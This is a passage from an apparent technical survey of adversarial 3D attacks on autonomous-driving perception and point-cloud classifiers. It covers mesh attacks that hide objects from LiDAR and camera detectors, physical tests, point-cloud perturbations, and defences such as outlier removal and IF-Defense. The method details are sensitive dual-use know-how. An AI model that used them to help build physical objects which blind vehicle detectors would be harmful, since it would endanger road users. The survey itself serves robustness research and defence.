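Here the search lowers precision only slightly more than the most harmful existing vehicle does. If precision with the original car was about as high as with the small vertex shifts, that vehicle accounts for 46.0 of the 48.4 points lost under Adv3D, or 95%, and shapes outside the library account for the other 2.4. This is a single scenario and an unusually vulnerable one, since the average drop over all 100 was only 8.1 points. But it suggests that the driving system struggled mostly with the ordinary range of vehicles on sale, and much less with subtle features that only an optimiser could find.

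Size alone could explain much of this. A small car intercepts fewer laser beams, and a motorway dataset contains few tiny city cars for a detector to learn from. The evaluation can add to the effect. A box half a metre too far forward still passes an IoU threshold of 0.7 on a car 4.5 metres long, but on a car 2.7 metres long the same error gives an IoU of 2.2/3.2, or 0.69, and counts as a miss. A control experiment could have separated size from shape by scaling the original car to the dimensions of the adversarial one without otherwise changing its form.

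Adv3D would still be useful even if the search contributed little. For a company that wants to know which vehicles its system handles badly, a failure with a car that people drive is more useful than one with an invented car. The company can use Adv3D's five numbers to quickly find the sizes and types of car that cause trouble, then take real examples of them from the library.

Real vehicles also vary in ways that three principal components cannot express. In *UrbanCAD* (2024), perception models that did well on a set of synthetic cars did much worse when the same cars had their doors open. A search over principal components computed from closed cars cannot produce an open door. A larger library covers more of this variation but takes a lot of compute to test. *SynthDrive* (2025) offers more than 2,000 3D assets, including irregular vehicles, fallen objects and portable traffic lights. At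 Adv3D's 12 minutes per run, trying 2,000 of them in one scenario would take about 400 GPU hours.

### Closed-loop tests since Adv3D

None of the prominent closed-loop studies from 2025 and 2026 searches over vehicle shape as Adv3D did. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) returned to varying the behaviour of other vehicles. It tested two camera-based driving systems on more than 500 real road segments with vehicles that cut in, brake suddenly or merge too fast, and both systems did notably worse. *OBJVanish* does search over shapes, and also varies distance, viewing angle and vehicle speed, but it scores LiDAR detectors rather than the resulting driving.

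The work most similar to Adv3D is *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a benchmark with hand-picked objects. It contains 100 pairs of short routes in the driving simulator CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one has a single change, such as an unfamiliar obstacle or a parked car at an odd angle. Across seven learned driving models, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the changed routes than on the unchanged ones. The paired design isolates the effect of each change more cleanly than a search does, but it can only test changes its designers thought of.

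Some of the failures are directly relevant to shape. On routes with unfamiliar obstacles, all four of the models that Gerstenecker and colleagues examined closely did very badly, even though the objects were large and plainly visible. The obstacle appeared clearly in the LiDAR scan of one model, TransFuser++, but the model drew no box around it. Another model, PlanT 2.0, gets the true positions of all objects from the simulator. Its combined score still fell by 69.5% when trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to the exact sizes and locations of objects in training. This supports Adv3D's case for testing the full system, because a planner can mishandle an unusual object even when perception has located it perfectly, and a test of the detector alone would not reveal that failure.

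*RECAST* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) raises doubts about what such tests measure. It tested one camera-based planner in 54 simulated encounters, in which a car cut in front, approached head-on or stood still facing the planner's vehicle, and repeated them with different 3D models of the same car, keeping the car's motion and bounding box unchanged. The planner avoided a collision in 12 of the 54 runs (22.2%) with a model reconstructed from the few views in the original recording, and in 34 (63.0%) with a complete model that a neural network had generated from a single image. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 26 to 56 percentage points.

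The reconstructed car had missing or distorted surfaces on the sides that the recording never showed. Having a complete car mattered much more than the quality of the replacement. A general-purpose image-to-3D network, without the vehicle training that Zhao and colleagues added, gave 33 collision-free runs. Models from *Asset Harvester* (2026), a pipeline that turns driving logs into 3D assets, gave 30. The experiment has no real footage of the same encounters, so we can't tell how often the planner would have crashed on a real road. But it shows that defects in a car's 3D model can change the outcome of a drive more than most deliberate attacks do.

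Adv3D is exposed to the same problem. Its search rewards any shape that makes the driving worse, including one whose oblong wheels or stray surfaces confuse the detector in a way that no real car would. LiDAR may be less sensitive than a camera to such defects, since it records no colour or texture, but nobody has measured this for PCA shapes. A simple check, based on Zhao and colleagues' procedure, would be to replace each harmful shape with a clean model of the same length, width and height and run the drive again. If the failure disappears, the cause was either a fine detail of the body or a flaw in the mesh, and an engineer could compare the two shapes.

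## Mesh attacks on LiDAR and camera perception

Adv3D's vertex baseline had to distort a car badly to change the model's output much, but it searched without gradients. Gradient attacks on mesh vertices predate SHIFT3D, and researchers have tested them more thoroughly, building some of the resulting objects and placing them in front of real sensors.

Three studies established mesh attacks on LiDAR and camera perception. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) introduced LidarAdv, which reshapes a box until a LiDAR detector misses it. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (Tu, Ren and colleagues, 2020) searched for a single piece of roof cargo that would hide any car carrying it from a LiDAR detector. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) attacked both sensors at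 once with MSF-ADV (MSF stands for multi-sensor fusion).

### From a laser point to a vertex

A mesh attack starts from an ordinary object and adds a displacement Δvᵢ to each vertex vᵢ. A simulated sensor then scans the altered mesh. For a ray from the sensor at s in direction e, the range to a triangle with normal n has a closed formula:

k = n·(p − s) / (n·e)

where p is any corner of the triangle. Tu and colleagues chose a mesh partly for this reason. An implicit surface such as an SDF is compact too, but finding where a ray meets it takes a numerical search, as in SHIFT3D.

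The point where the ray lands is a weighted average of the triangle's three corners, with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1. If corner j moves by a small δv, the range changes by

δk = wⱼ (n·δv) / (n·e)

This is the ray formula again, and its values are still large at grazing angles. If a ray hits the middle of a triangle head-on, each corner has a weight of 1/3, so moving one corner 3 centimetres towards the sensor shortens the range by 1 centimetre.

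Each laser point therefore contributes gradient to only three vertices. Vertices on the far side of the object or in gaps between the rays get none. With an SDF decoder, every laser point contributes to the gradient of the whole code, so a few points on the bonnet can also reshape the boot. Mesh vertices aren't linked in this way, so neighbouring ones can move in quite different directions.

Many LiDAR detectors are also hard to differentiate through because they divide space into cells and use totals such as the number of points per cell. This count stays the same when a point moves within its cell and jumps by one when the point crosses into another, so its derivative with respect to the point's position is zero or undefined. LidarAdv and MSF-ADV replace the count with a soft version that splits each point among the eight nearest cells. For example, a point 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 cell widths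 from the centre of its cell along the three axes adds 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504 to that cell's count, instead of 1.

A steeper weighting function brings this close to 1, but it leaves almost no gradient except near the cell walls. In tests on 20 scenes, making the function ten times steeper cut MSF-ADV's success rate from 100% to 60%, and making it ten times flatter cut the rate to 75%.

The adversarial loss of Tu and colleagues has the same form as SHIFT3D's.

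### Smoothness and size limits

Tu and colleagues apply the Laplacian loss to vertex positions, which pulls each vertex towards the average of its neighbours. LidarAdv and MSF-ADV apply it to displacements:

L_smooth = Σᵢ Σ_q |Δvᵢ − Δv_q|²

where q runs over the neighbours of vertex i. Suppose every vertex on a flat patch has six neighbours, and one vertex moves out by 2 centimetres. Its six connections each count twice, so the penalty is 12 × 2² = 48 square centimetres. If the whole patch moves out by 2 centimetres, the penalty inside it is zero.

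With the displacement version, the penalty is zero at the start, even for a box with sharp corners. The position version penalises those corners from the start, so it tends to round them off. The position version also favours small objects, since shrinking a mesh by 10% lowers the penalty by 19%. Neither version encodes what real objects look like, and a smooth lump gets a low penalty under both.

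Tu and colleagues limit the object's size by passing each vertex coordinate through a function that levels off, so that no vertex can leave a fixed box or cross to the other side of the object's centre. MSF-ADV caps the movement of each vertex at 2 centimetres along each axis.

The second limit largely determined how different the object looked, because the search pushed nearly every coordinate as far as it could go. The three movements of a vertex can add up to at most 6 centimetres, and in the main experiments they averaged between 5.6 and 6.0. Tightening the limit from 2 centimetres to half a centimetre in one setting still left a success rate of 76%, down from 100%.

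### What a fixed list of triangles guarantees

For a closed surface in one piece, the numbers of vertices V, edges E and triangles F satisfy Euler's formula:

V − E + F = 2 − 2h

where h is the number of holes that pass through the solid. Each triangle has three edges and shares each of them with one other triangle, so E = 3F/2. The sphere of Tu and colleagues has 320 triangles, hence 480 edges, and 162 − 480 + 320 = 2, which gives h = 0. Moving vertices changes none of these numbers. The search can press a dent right through to the far side, but it can't open a hole there or split the object in two.

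The surface also stays watertight, in the sense that no triangle loses a neighbour, but it can still pass through itself. If two vertices 3 centimetres apart each move 2 centimetres towards the other, they end up in reversed order and the surface folds over. In MSF-ADV's objects, 88.7% of the triangles cut through others when the search ran without the Laplacian term, and 14.4% did with it. Also simplifying the mesh reduced this to 0.5%, but the success rate fell from 100% to 92%.

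Commercial printing software accepted all of these objects, even those in which most triangles intersected, so passing its check is weak evidence of a shape's quality. An SDF surface cannot cross itself, because the function has one value at each point, which places the point either inside or outside the shape.

### LidarAdv and the first drive-by test

LidarAdv attacked the LiDAR perception of Apollo, Baidu's open driving platform. The team inserted a box into a recorded scan and reshaped it, testing 45 combinations of position and orientation for each of two sizes. The gradient search hid the 50-centimetre object in 32 of the 45 cases and the 75-centimetre one in 23. An evolutionary search without gradients hid them in 28 and 16 cases. The gradient search did better, as expected, but with so few cases the difference could be chance. The researchers also found that its shapes were visibly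 smoother.

An object that works in only one position poses little danger to a moving car, so the team optimised a single shape over a set of positions and orientations, adding up the losses, and printed it at full size. As a car with a 64-beam LiDAR drove past, Apollo missed the object in all 36 scans, but detected a plain box of the same size in 12 of 18 scans.

The test showed that a shape found in simulation could keep its effect in front of a real sensor, but the test was very short. At ten scans per second, a common rate for such sensors, 36 scans take less than four seconds, and successive scans of one object are nearly identical. The detector also missed the plain box in a third of that box's scans, so the box was already hard for it to detect.

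### One object for every car

Tu and colleagues criticised LidarAdv for fitting an object to a few particular scans. They wanted a universal object, one that works in scenes the search has never used. They optimised one mesh over 6,864 cars in the KITTI dataset and tested it on 6,544 others. The attack moved mesh vertices and used signed distance functions only to find each car's roof. To do this, they fitted each car with a shape from a small PCA space of these functions, the kind of space Adv3D later searched.

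The object hid about 80% of the cars from PIXOR, a detector that uses a bird's-eye view of the scene, while an unaltered sphere of the same size had little effect. A car counts as hidden if the detector no longer returns a box with an IoU above 0.7, so a displaced box can count the same as no box at all. Recall also dropped clearly at the other thresholds plotted.

Results varied widely between detectors. The table gives the success rates when the object came from a search against one detector and the team tested it on another:

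| Search against | PIXOR | PointRCNN | PointPillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | 77.3% | 20.1% | 8.2% |
| PointRCNN | 33.3% | 32.3% | 20.5% |
| PointPillars | 54.9% | 28.4% | 57.5% |

An object optimised against PIXOR had almost no effect on PointPillars, but one optimised against PointPillars transferred fairly well to PIXOR. PIXOR reduces the scan to occupied and empty cells, while PointPillars processes the points within each column before combining them. Giving PIXOR PointPillars-style input, with the rest of the network unchanged, made it much more robust, so much of its weakness came from how it prepared its data.

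Six ordinary objects, such as pieces of furniture, also hid the car when placed on its roof, in 14% to 27% of cases before any adversarial search. Moving their vertices by at most 3 centimetres raised this to between 23% and 69%, and a separate classifier still recognised the objects about as reliably as before. The results for the unaltered objects may matter more to developers, because people do carry furniture on their cars.

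The defence was to retrain PIXOR with random closed meshes on the roofs of some cars. The attack's success rate fell from 77.3% to 14.4%, even with a new search against the retrained detector, and average precision on ordinary data rose slightly, from 74.4 to 74.9. By comparison, SHIFT3D's fine-tuning closed only 3% of the gap between altered and ordinary cars. Even crude meshes helped PIXOR because its original training data contained almost no roof cargo.

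Despite the title of the paper, Tu and colleagues built nothing. All of these rates come from simulated scans.

### One shape against two sensors

Driving systems often combine a camera with a LiDAR on the assumption that an attack will fool at most one of them. Cao and colleagues pointed out that an object's shape affects both. MSF-ADV renders the same mesh as a camera image and as a laser scan, adds the losses of the two detectors, and uses the gradients to move the vertices without changing the object's colour. An attack counts as successful only if both detectors miss the object.

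The attack's success rate was between 91% and 100% across three kinds of object and four pairs of detectors, with 100 recorded scenes for each. Random displacements of similar size succeeded in 8% of scenes. Objects made for one pair of detectors fooled another pair about 75% of the time. In a survey of 105 drivers, about 60% accepted the altered object as a genuine example of its kind, and a similar share accepted the original.

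A genetic algorithm with the same 2-centimetre cap succeeded in only 9% of scenes, even though it tried twice as many shapes as the gradient search. Tu and colleagues, by contrast, had found almost no difference between a genetic algorithm and gradients. A likely reason is that they let vertices move by tens of centimetres, which leaves many harmful shapes to find by chance. A tight cap probably leaves far fewer, so gradients help much more.

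The physical evidence comes in three parts, each with something missing:

- A printed object at full size, tested with a real LiDAR on a real road but without a camera. An older Apollo detector found it in 1 of 108 scans and found a plain box in 84 of 99.
- A model at about one-seventh scale, tested with a real camera and a real LiDAR in a laboratory. Both detectors missed the altered object at 18 of 20 positions, whereas the unaltered one was visible to at least one of them at 19.
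- A complete drive, in a simulator only. Apollo hit the altered object in all 100 runs and stopped for the ordinary one in all 100. The runs repeated one scenario with small random differences.

It is unclear why the LiDAR detector missed the scale model, because the LiDAR may not have resolved the details that the search had optimised. If the 2-centimetre cap applied to the printed model too, the largest change along any axis was 3 millimetres. An error of 1 centimetre in the measured range would become almost 7 centimetres after the program scaled the scan up to full size. The full-size test doesn't have this problem, but nobody has yet shown a built object defeating both sensors at full size, or a real vehicle failing to brake for one.

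### Consistency across cameras

Newer camera systems combine images from several cameras into a top-down map and detect objects on that map. A printed pattern that works from one angle may fail against such a system because other cameras and later frames show it differently. *SABER* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore optimises one object to work across all views. The object stands near other vehicles without touching them and is meant to make the detector miss those vehicles or report ones that aren't there.

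SABER varies the colours of a cylinder and moves each of its vertices by up to 10 centimetres. The program draws the cylinder into every camera image in correct perspective and hides the parts that lie behind nearer objects. When these parts were left visible, the attack made one detector miss 61% of the vehicles it had found beside a plain grey cylinder. Hiding them reduced this rate to 45%, and reduced the rate for another detector from 41% to 25%. Part of the attack's apparent success therefore came from drawing parts of the cylinder that the camera would not have seen.

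The researchers also separated shape from colour. They measured mean average precision (mAP), the average of AP over all object classes, for a detector called BEVDet, without the step that hides covered parts:

| What the search changed | mAP |
|---|---|
| Nothing (grey cylinder) | 0.263 |
| Shape only | 0.252 |
| Colour only | 0.136 |
| Shape and colour | 0.130 |

Shape alone produced about 8% of the total drop, so SABER is weak evidence about adversarial geometry. A looser cap might have given shape a larger role, and we can infer little about LiDAR from this result because LiDAR does not detect colour the way a camera does. The physical test adds no evidence about shape, because Li and colleagues kept the shape fixed and printed only the colours. They show individual failures in front of a real camera but give no success rate.

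Fixed connectivity keeps a surface watertight only if the mesh was properly joined at the start, and SABER's cylinder may not have been. It has 3,240 triangles and 1,642 vertices, but by Euler's formula, a closed surface without holes that has 3,240 triangles needs 1,622 vertices. Extra vertices usually mean that two parts of the surface keep separate copies of the points along a shared seam. The seam can open if a search moves those copies independently.

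*AdvMTO* (2026) builds the object from small flat discs instead of a mesh, each with its own position, direction and colour. It optimises appearance and geometry together, within set bounds. Because no triangles join the discs, the number of holes in the object can change, but the result isn't guaranteed to be a closed solid.

### Searching over descriptions

*OBJVanish* searches over text phrases instead of vertex positions. Each phrase combines a verb, an object and a pose, giving 7 × 13 × 8 = 728 possibilities. A text-to-3D model turns the chosen phrase into a person with an object. The program places this figure in a simulated LiDAR scan and backpropagates the detector's gradient through the generator to weights on the possible phrases.

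An SDF decoder trained on cars keeps an object plausible by limiting its form to blends of the training shapes. *OBJVanish* instead limits which objects the generator can combine. All 13 exist, so people can recreate a result with real things instead of printing it. The generator may still get the arrangement wrong. *OBJVanish* shows generated figures that look inconsistent from different sides and objects that appear somewhere other than where the phrase places them.

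The search adds less to the attack than the headline success rate implies. Averaged over six detectors, the optimised phrases hid the pedestrian in 87.7% of cases, but random phrases from the same lists did so in 71.0%. Most of the effect comes from the carried object, which changes the person's outline whichever phrases are chosen. There are only 728 combinations, so a developer could test all of them to find the worst case for certain.

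In a comparison on the PointRCNN detector, *OBJVanish* reported a success rate of 94.6% for its own attack and 79.3% for its own version of the method of Tu and colleagues. The original study of that method reported 32.3% against the same detector. The two results for the method involve different targets, scenes and definitions of success, which shows why success rates from different experiments are hard to compare.

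Tests with real people and a stationary 128-beam LiDAR gave success rates between 82% and 91% when the person walked towards the sensor. The team does not report how often the detectors missed the same people without the objects, so it is unclear how much of the failure the objects caused.

### Mesh search and SDF search compared

Mesh and SDF searches differ more in what each variable does than in how many variables they have. The roof object has 486 coordinates and SABER's cylinder has 4,926, not counting colours, while a DeepSDF code has 256 numbers. A vertex coordinate changes only a few triangles, so a mesh search can put a dent anywhere, including places where no training shape has one. This makes it better for finding the worst small change to a given object. It also takes more computation as the detail grows, because halving the edge length quadruples the number of vertices, while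 the length of an SDF code stays the same.

In principle, an SDF has an advantage over a mesh because its decoder can change the shape's topology, such as by opening a gap under a spoiler or joining two parts, which a mesh with a fixed list of triangles can't do. So far this has made little practical difference to attacks on driving systems. SHIFT3D and Adv3D report no failure that depended on a new hole, and a few hundred laser points would often miss a small one.

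Mesh and SDF searches keep a shape realistic in different ways. A mesh search with a 2-centimetre cap on displacement keeps the object close to its starting shape. It needs no collection of training shapes, so it works equally well for a one-off object for which no decoder exists. An SDF search can turn an estate car into a hatchback, which the capped mesh search cannot. The result may still be a credible car, although much of the surface has moved by far more than 2 centimetres. Small displacements of one mesh therefore cannot show whether a detector copes with the variety of cars on the road. Loosening the cap doesn't help, since a smooth deformation can still produce a shape that is not a car.

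The evidence from built objects is entirely on the side of the other methods:

| Attack | Test with a built object |
|---|---|
| LidarAdv | full size, LiDAR, 36 scans |
| Roof object of Tu and colleagues | none |
| MSF-ADV | full size with LiDAR, 108 scans; scale model with both sensors |
| SABER | printed colours on a fixed shape |
| *OBJVanish* | people with real objects, LiDAR |
| SHIFT3D and Adv3D | none |

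Later work confirms that mesh attacks can work in the physical world as well as in simulation, though less effectively. In *AE-Morpher*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) still describe fooling physical LiDAR detectors as challenging. They rebuilt adversarial objects to make them more robust and achieved an average success rate of 71.4% in real tests over 12 metres of motion. Cheng and colleagues compared simulated and physical attacks and concluded that simulation can substitute for physical tests, but they identified reflectivity as a neglected influence.

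That conclusion may not extend to the cars in SHIFT3D. A simulator that returns an echo from every ray is close to accurate for a printed object, which is usually made of one opaque material, but not for a car's glass and paint. The SDF doesn't prevent a physical test, since marching cubes turns the final shape into a mesh that a workshop could use. But a full-size car body costs far more to build than a box, and a shell of one material would leave out the glass and paint that make the simulated result uncertain.

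## Point-cloud attacks and smooth deformations

Most published attacks on 3D networks edit a list of points rather than a triangle mesh. They usually target a classifier that takes about a thousand points from the surface of one object and predicts its class. The standard test set, ModelNet40, contains 12,311 computer models from 40 classes of man-made objects. Its point clouds cover each object on all sides, so they differ from a LiDAR scan even before an attack.

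### Moving, adding and deleting points

The simplest attack takes one step along the classifier's gradient. Write the whole cloud as one long vector x, and let J be the classifier's loss for the correct class. In the version of Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, the altered cloud is

x′ = x + ε ∇J / |∇J|

where ε is the total length of the change. With 1,024 points and ε = 1, an even spread would move every point by 1/√1,024, or about 0.03. The same budget would also allow a single point to jump by 1, which is the radius of the sphere that encloses the object. Two variants rule out such jumps. One gives each point its own step of length ε. The other moves every coordinate up or down by exactly ε, which leaves each point only eight directions to choose from.

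One step of the attack fooled PointNet, an early and still widely used classifier, on 58.8% of the clouds it had classified correctly. Ten steps fooled it on 90.1%. PointNet applies the same small network to every point and keeps only the largest value of each feature across all points. A point that supplies none of these maxima gets no gradient, so the attack does not move it.

PointNet looked fairly robust at first. *A Deeper Look at 3D Shape Classifiers* (Su, Gadelha and colleagues, 2018) used similar gradient steps to attack three kinds of network and found PointNet harder to fool than networks that work on voxels or rendered images. Stronger attacks soon reduced PointNet's accuracy to zero.

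Liu and colleagues also tested an attack that leaves the object's surface unchanged. After computing the new points, they project each one back onto the triangle it came from, so the points can only slide along the surface. The attack still fooled PointNet on 26.0% of clouds and its successor, PointNet++, on 24.5%. In these cases the classifier's output changed because of where the points lay on the surface, and no change to the object itself would reproduce the failure.

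Attacks can also add or delete points. In tests reported in *IF-Defense* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2020), adding points lowered PointNet's accuracy from 88.4% to zero, and deleting the 200 points most important to its classifications lowered it to 40.2%. Deletion is the most natural of these changes because every remaining point still lies on the real surface and another object could hide the missing part. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) reports that moving points has nevertheless received the most attention.

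### Chamfer and Hausdorff distances

To keep the changes small, an attack needs a measure of the distance between two clouds A and B. The Chamfer distance looks up the nearest neighbour of every point in the other cloud and averages the squared distances in both directions:

C(A, B) = (1/|A|) Σ_a min_b |a − b|² + (1/|B|) Σ_b min_a |a − b|²

Some researchers leave out the square or keep only one direction. The Hausdorff distance takes the largest nearest-neighbour distance instead of the average:

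H(A, B) = max{ max_a min_b |a − b|, max_b min_a |a − b| }

Suppose an attack raises the last of three points at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) by 0.3. The other two points still have exact matches, so the mean squared distance to the nearest point is 0.3²/3 = 0.03 in each direction. The Chamfer distance adds the two directions, giving 0.06, and the Hausdorff distance is 0.3. Raising all three points by 0.173 instead gives the same Chamfer distance, but a Hausdorff distance of 0.173.

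The more points a cloud has, the farther a single point can jump for the same Chamfer distance. In a cloud of 1,024 points, one point that ends up a unit away from all the others adds 1/1,024, or about 0.001. Moving every point off the surface by 0.022 gives the same value. An attack with a Chamfer penalty can therefore concentrate its change in a few stray points. A Hausdorff penalty prevents this, but it depends only on the point that moves farthest, so any number of other points can move up to that distance without increasing it.

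The Chamfer distance is also large for some changes that look harmless. In Wu and colleagues' tests on PointNet, deleting 200 points gave an average Chamfer distance of 0.0047, about five times the 0.0009 from moving points off the surface.

### Points that no sensor would return

A LiDAR point lies on a known ray, at the first surface the ray meets. An attack that moves the point sideways takes it off that ray, and one that moves it backwards puts it behind the surface, where the beam couldn't reach. Even moving a point straight towards the sensor can require an impossible object. Suppose neighbouring beams hit a car door at points 7 centimetres apart, and the attack pulls one point 30 centimetres forward and leaves the others in place. A surface through all of them would need a spike 30 centimetres long and less than 14 centimetres wide at its base.

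Building an object from an adversarial point cloud requires fitting a surface to the altered points, and the fit tends to smooth away the displacements that fooled the classifier. An SDF search avoids this step because it changes the surface first and then computes the points from it.

### Removing outliers and resampling

Stray points are easy to find. For each point i, Liu and colleagues compute dᵢ, the average distance to its ten nearest neighbours, and delete the point if

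dᵢ > mean(d) + std(d)

where the mean and standard deviation cover the whole cloud. If the averages are typically 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the limit is 0.08. A point floating 0.3 away from the rest is far above it.

On a subset of 16 easily distinguished classes, this lowered the error rate under the ten-step attack from 74.2% to 16.2%, though it led to a 2.6% error rate on unaltered clouds. Training the classifier on attacked clouds lowered the error rate under attack only to 37.1%. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to PointNet's use of maxima. Once the displaced points are gone, the untouched points they had overshadowed supply the maxima again.

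Random resampling is an even cruder method that deletes about half of the points at random, yet in Wu and colleagues' tests it restored PointNet's accuracy from zero to 77.5%. The attack had probably tuned its displaced points to work together, so losing half of them made the rest less effective. Neither method helps against attacks that delete points, because these leave no altered points to remove and neither method restores the missing ones.

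### IF-Defense: an implicit function as the repair tool

IF-Defense fills in missing parts with the kind of decoder that an SDF search uses to create shapes. This decoder predicts occupancy, the probability that a point lies inside the solid, instead of signed distance. The defence first removes outliers. An encoder then turns the remaining points into a latent code z, and the decoder o(z, x) defines a surface. Wu and colleagues trained the decoder only on clean objects, which biases the surface towards a normal, complete object, as when DeepSDF completes a chair seen from one side.

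The obvious next step is to extract a mesh with marching cubes and sample new points from it. This sometimes loses thin parts. In one example, a chair came back without its legs and PointNet took it for a monitor. The better version keeps the code fixed and moves the points, by minimising

Σᵢ CE(o(z, xᵢ), 0.2) + λ R(x)

over the point positions xᵢ. The cross-entropy CE is smallest where the occupancy is 0.2, the value Wu and colleagues use for the surface. The term R pushes crowded points apart, which undoes changes in sampling density. Far from the predicted surface the occupancy is nearly constant and exerts no pull, so points on a chair leg that the decoder missed stay where they are. A true distance function would drag them onto the seat.

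The table gives PointNet's accuracy in per cent under different attacks:

| Attack | No defence | Random sampling | Outlier removal | IF-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 87.4 | 87.9 | 87.6 |
| Move points | 0.0 | 77.5 | 82.8 | 86.3 |
| Move points, keeping neighbours close | 8.5 | 57.4 | 76.6 | 87.0 |
| Delete 200 points | 40.2 | 39.5 | 42.6 | 64.6 |
| Deform the shape with a generative network | 4.4 | 11.7 | 34.9 | 48.1 |

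IF-Defense adds little against stray points, which simpler methods already remove, but it helps much more against point deletion and deformation. It is still weak against deformation. Even with the defence, PointNet++ was only 17.5% accurate under the generative attack.

In these tests the attacker did not know about the defence. Wu and colleagues therefore designed an attack that targets the defence by distorting the field that the decoder predicts. This attack reduced accuracy to between 60% and 66% on four classifiers. An attacker might do better, because this attack used no gradient from the classifier. The team judged that outlier removal and the repair steps couldn't be differentiated, but SHIFT3D also has a search step with no derivative, and it calculates the gradient with a formula.

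### Low-frequency displacement

An attack that survives cleaning has to change the shape as a whole, and one way is to permit only displacements that vary slowly over the surface. Every surface has a natural set of patterns for this, the eigenfunctions of its Laplacian, which resemble the vibration patterns of a drum skin. The first is constant, and later ones vary more and more quickly. The student report of Ben-Shlomo and Men (2021), in *Generating Band-Limited Adversarial Surfaces Using Neural Networks*, sets out the method, which comes from Mariani and colleagues. The displacement of all n vertices is

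V = Φ v

where the k columns of Φ hold the first k patterns and v is a table of k × 3 numbers that the attack optimises.

On the unit sphere, the first four patterns are the constant function and the coordinates x, y and z. Displacements built from these four are set by 12 numbers and can shift, rotate or stretch the ball into any ellipsoid. They can't produce a dent or a spike, however large the numbers get. Adding the next five patterns lets the ball bend like a banana. The Laplacian penalty in mesh attacks discourages spikes, but the search can still produce one if it lowers the rest of the loss by more than the penalty adds. A limit on k rules spikes out. Fine detail already on the object survives because the limit applies only to the displacement.

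Mariani and colleagues also penalise changes in the distances between neighbouring vertices, so inflating an animal's leg is penalised much more than lifting it. In a comparison by Rampini, Pestarini and colleagues (2021) in *Universal Spectral Adversarial Attacks for Deformable Shapes*, this method fooled a mesh classifier on all the animal models and 94.3% of the faces.

Rampini and colleagues wanted one perturbation that works on many shapes. A displacement of one horse's vertices doesn't transfer to a mesh with different vertices, or even to the same horse in a new pose. They instead perturb the Laplacian's eigenvalues, which give the frequency of each eigenfunction. These eigenvalues hardly change with pose, and they exist for any mesh or point cloud. The attack multiplies each eigenvalue λᵢ by its own factor 1 + ρᵢ, which is the same for every shape, then searches for a smooth displacement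 that gives the shape its new eigenvalues.

With factors found on 15 shapes, the attack fooled PointNet on 80.8% of faces not used in the search, and a mesh classifier on 49.2%. This second stage applies the factors to new shapes without using the classifier. Faces and animals were too different to share one set of factors.

The study also supports the earlier point that the size of a change is a poor measure of how natural it looks. When Rampini and colleagues allowed more patterns, the average vertex displacement fell but curvature distortion rose. A smooth attack has to move more of the shape but still looks less suspicious.

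Ben-Shlomo and Men tried to train a network that outputs v in a single pass, without a new search for each shape. It fooled the classifier mainly on the 70 body scans it had trained on and did not generalise to others.

### SAGA: attacking the network that rebuilds the shape

*SAGA* (Stolik, Lang and Avidan, 2022) uses low-frequency displacement to attack a mesh autoencoder, a network that compresses a shape to a short code and rebuilds it. The attack alters one person's face slightly so that the autoencoder rebuilds another person's face. It adds adjustable numbers to the coefficients of the 500 lowest frequencies and chooses them to minimise the distance between the rebuilt mesh and the target, plus penalties for changes in edge length and smoothness. For animal shapes, such as a cow to be rebuilt as a leopard, it uses the 2,000 lowest frequencies.

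With SAGA, a separate classifier recognised the rebuilt shape as the target in 99.3% of 5,500 face pairs and 67.0% of 1,000 animal pairs. An earlier point-cloud attack from the same group reached 96.2% and 46.7%. The attacks differed more in how easily their changes could be detected. On faces, a network trained to detect altered meshes was right 98.6% of the time with the point-cloud attack but 53.7% with SAGA, which is little better than guessing.

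The point-cloud attack exchanged the positions of vertices. This leaves the set of points unchanged, so the Chamfer distance is zero. On a mesh, however, each triangle stays attached to the same vertex indices, so the exchange crumples the surface and reveals the attack.

SAGA also bears on defences that rebuild a shape before classifying it. The researchers passed animals altered by Rampini and colleagues' method through the autoencoder, which reduced the rate at which they fooled the classifier from 86% to 1.6%, much as IF-Defense repairs point clouds. SAGA's own animals came out as a different species in 82.5% of cases, because the attack targeted the rebuilding step. A rebuilding network thus protects a classifier well only when the attack does not target that network. The researchers give only individual examples, without success rates, to show that SAGA works on other autoencoders or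 on one trained with smoothed shapes as a defence.

### Cages

A cage is a coarse closed mesh around an object. Each point of the object is a weighted average of the cage's corners cⱼ, and the weights stay the same when the corners move:

pᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ cⱼ, with Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = 1 and wᵢⱼ ≥ 0

If the cage is a unit square in two dimensions, the centre has a weight of 0.25 for each corner, so pulling the top right corner out by 0.4 moves the centre by 0.1. A point at (0.9, 0.9) can have a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for that corner, and then moves by about 0.32. Neighbouring points have similar weights and move together, so a single point cannot move away from its neighbours on its own.

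CageAttack (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2025, *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack*) fits such a cage to each cloud, with more corners where the object is complicated. It then uses the classifier's gradient to move the corners. On ModelNet40 it fooled each of six classifiers on every cloud. The table compares it with four other attacks on PointNet. The last column gives the success rate when the same clouds are given to DGCNN, a classifier that links each point to its neighbours. All figures are percentages.

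| Attack | No defence | Outlier removal | IF-Defense | Transfer to DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-ADV (single points) | 100.0 | 13.3 | 9.4 | 16.9 |
| MeshAttack (mesh vertices) | 96.6 | 48.0 | 23.7 | 60.7 |
| HiT-ADV (local deformation) | 100.0 | 32.9 | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| Mani-ADV (stretched surface) | 93.8 | 87.0 | 81.4 | 61.9 |
| CageAttack | 100.0 | 67.6 | 25.2 | 68.6 |

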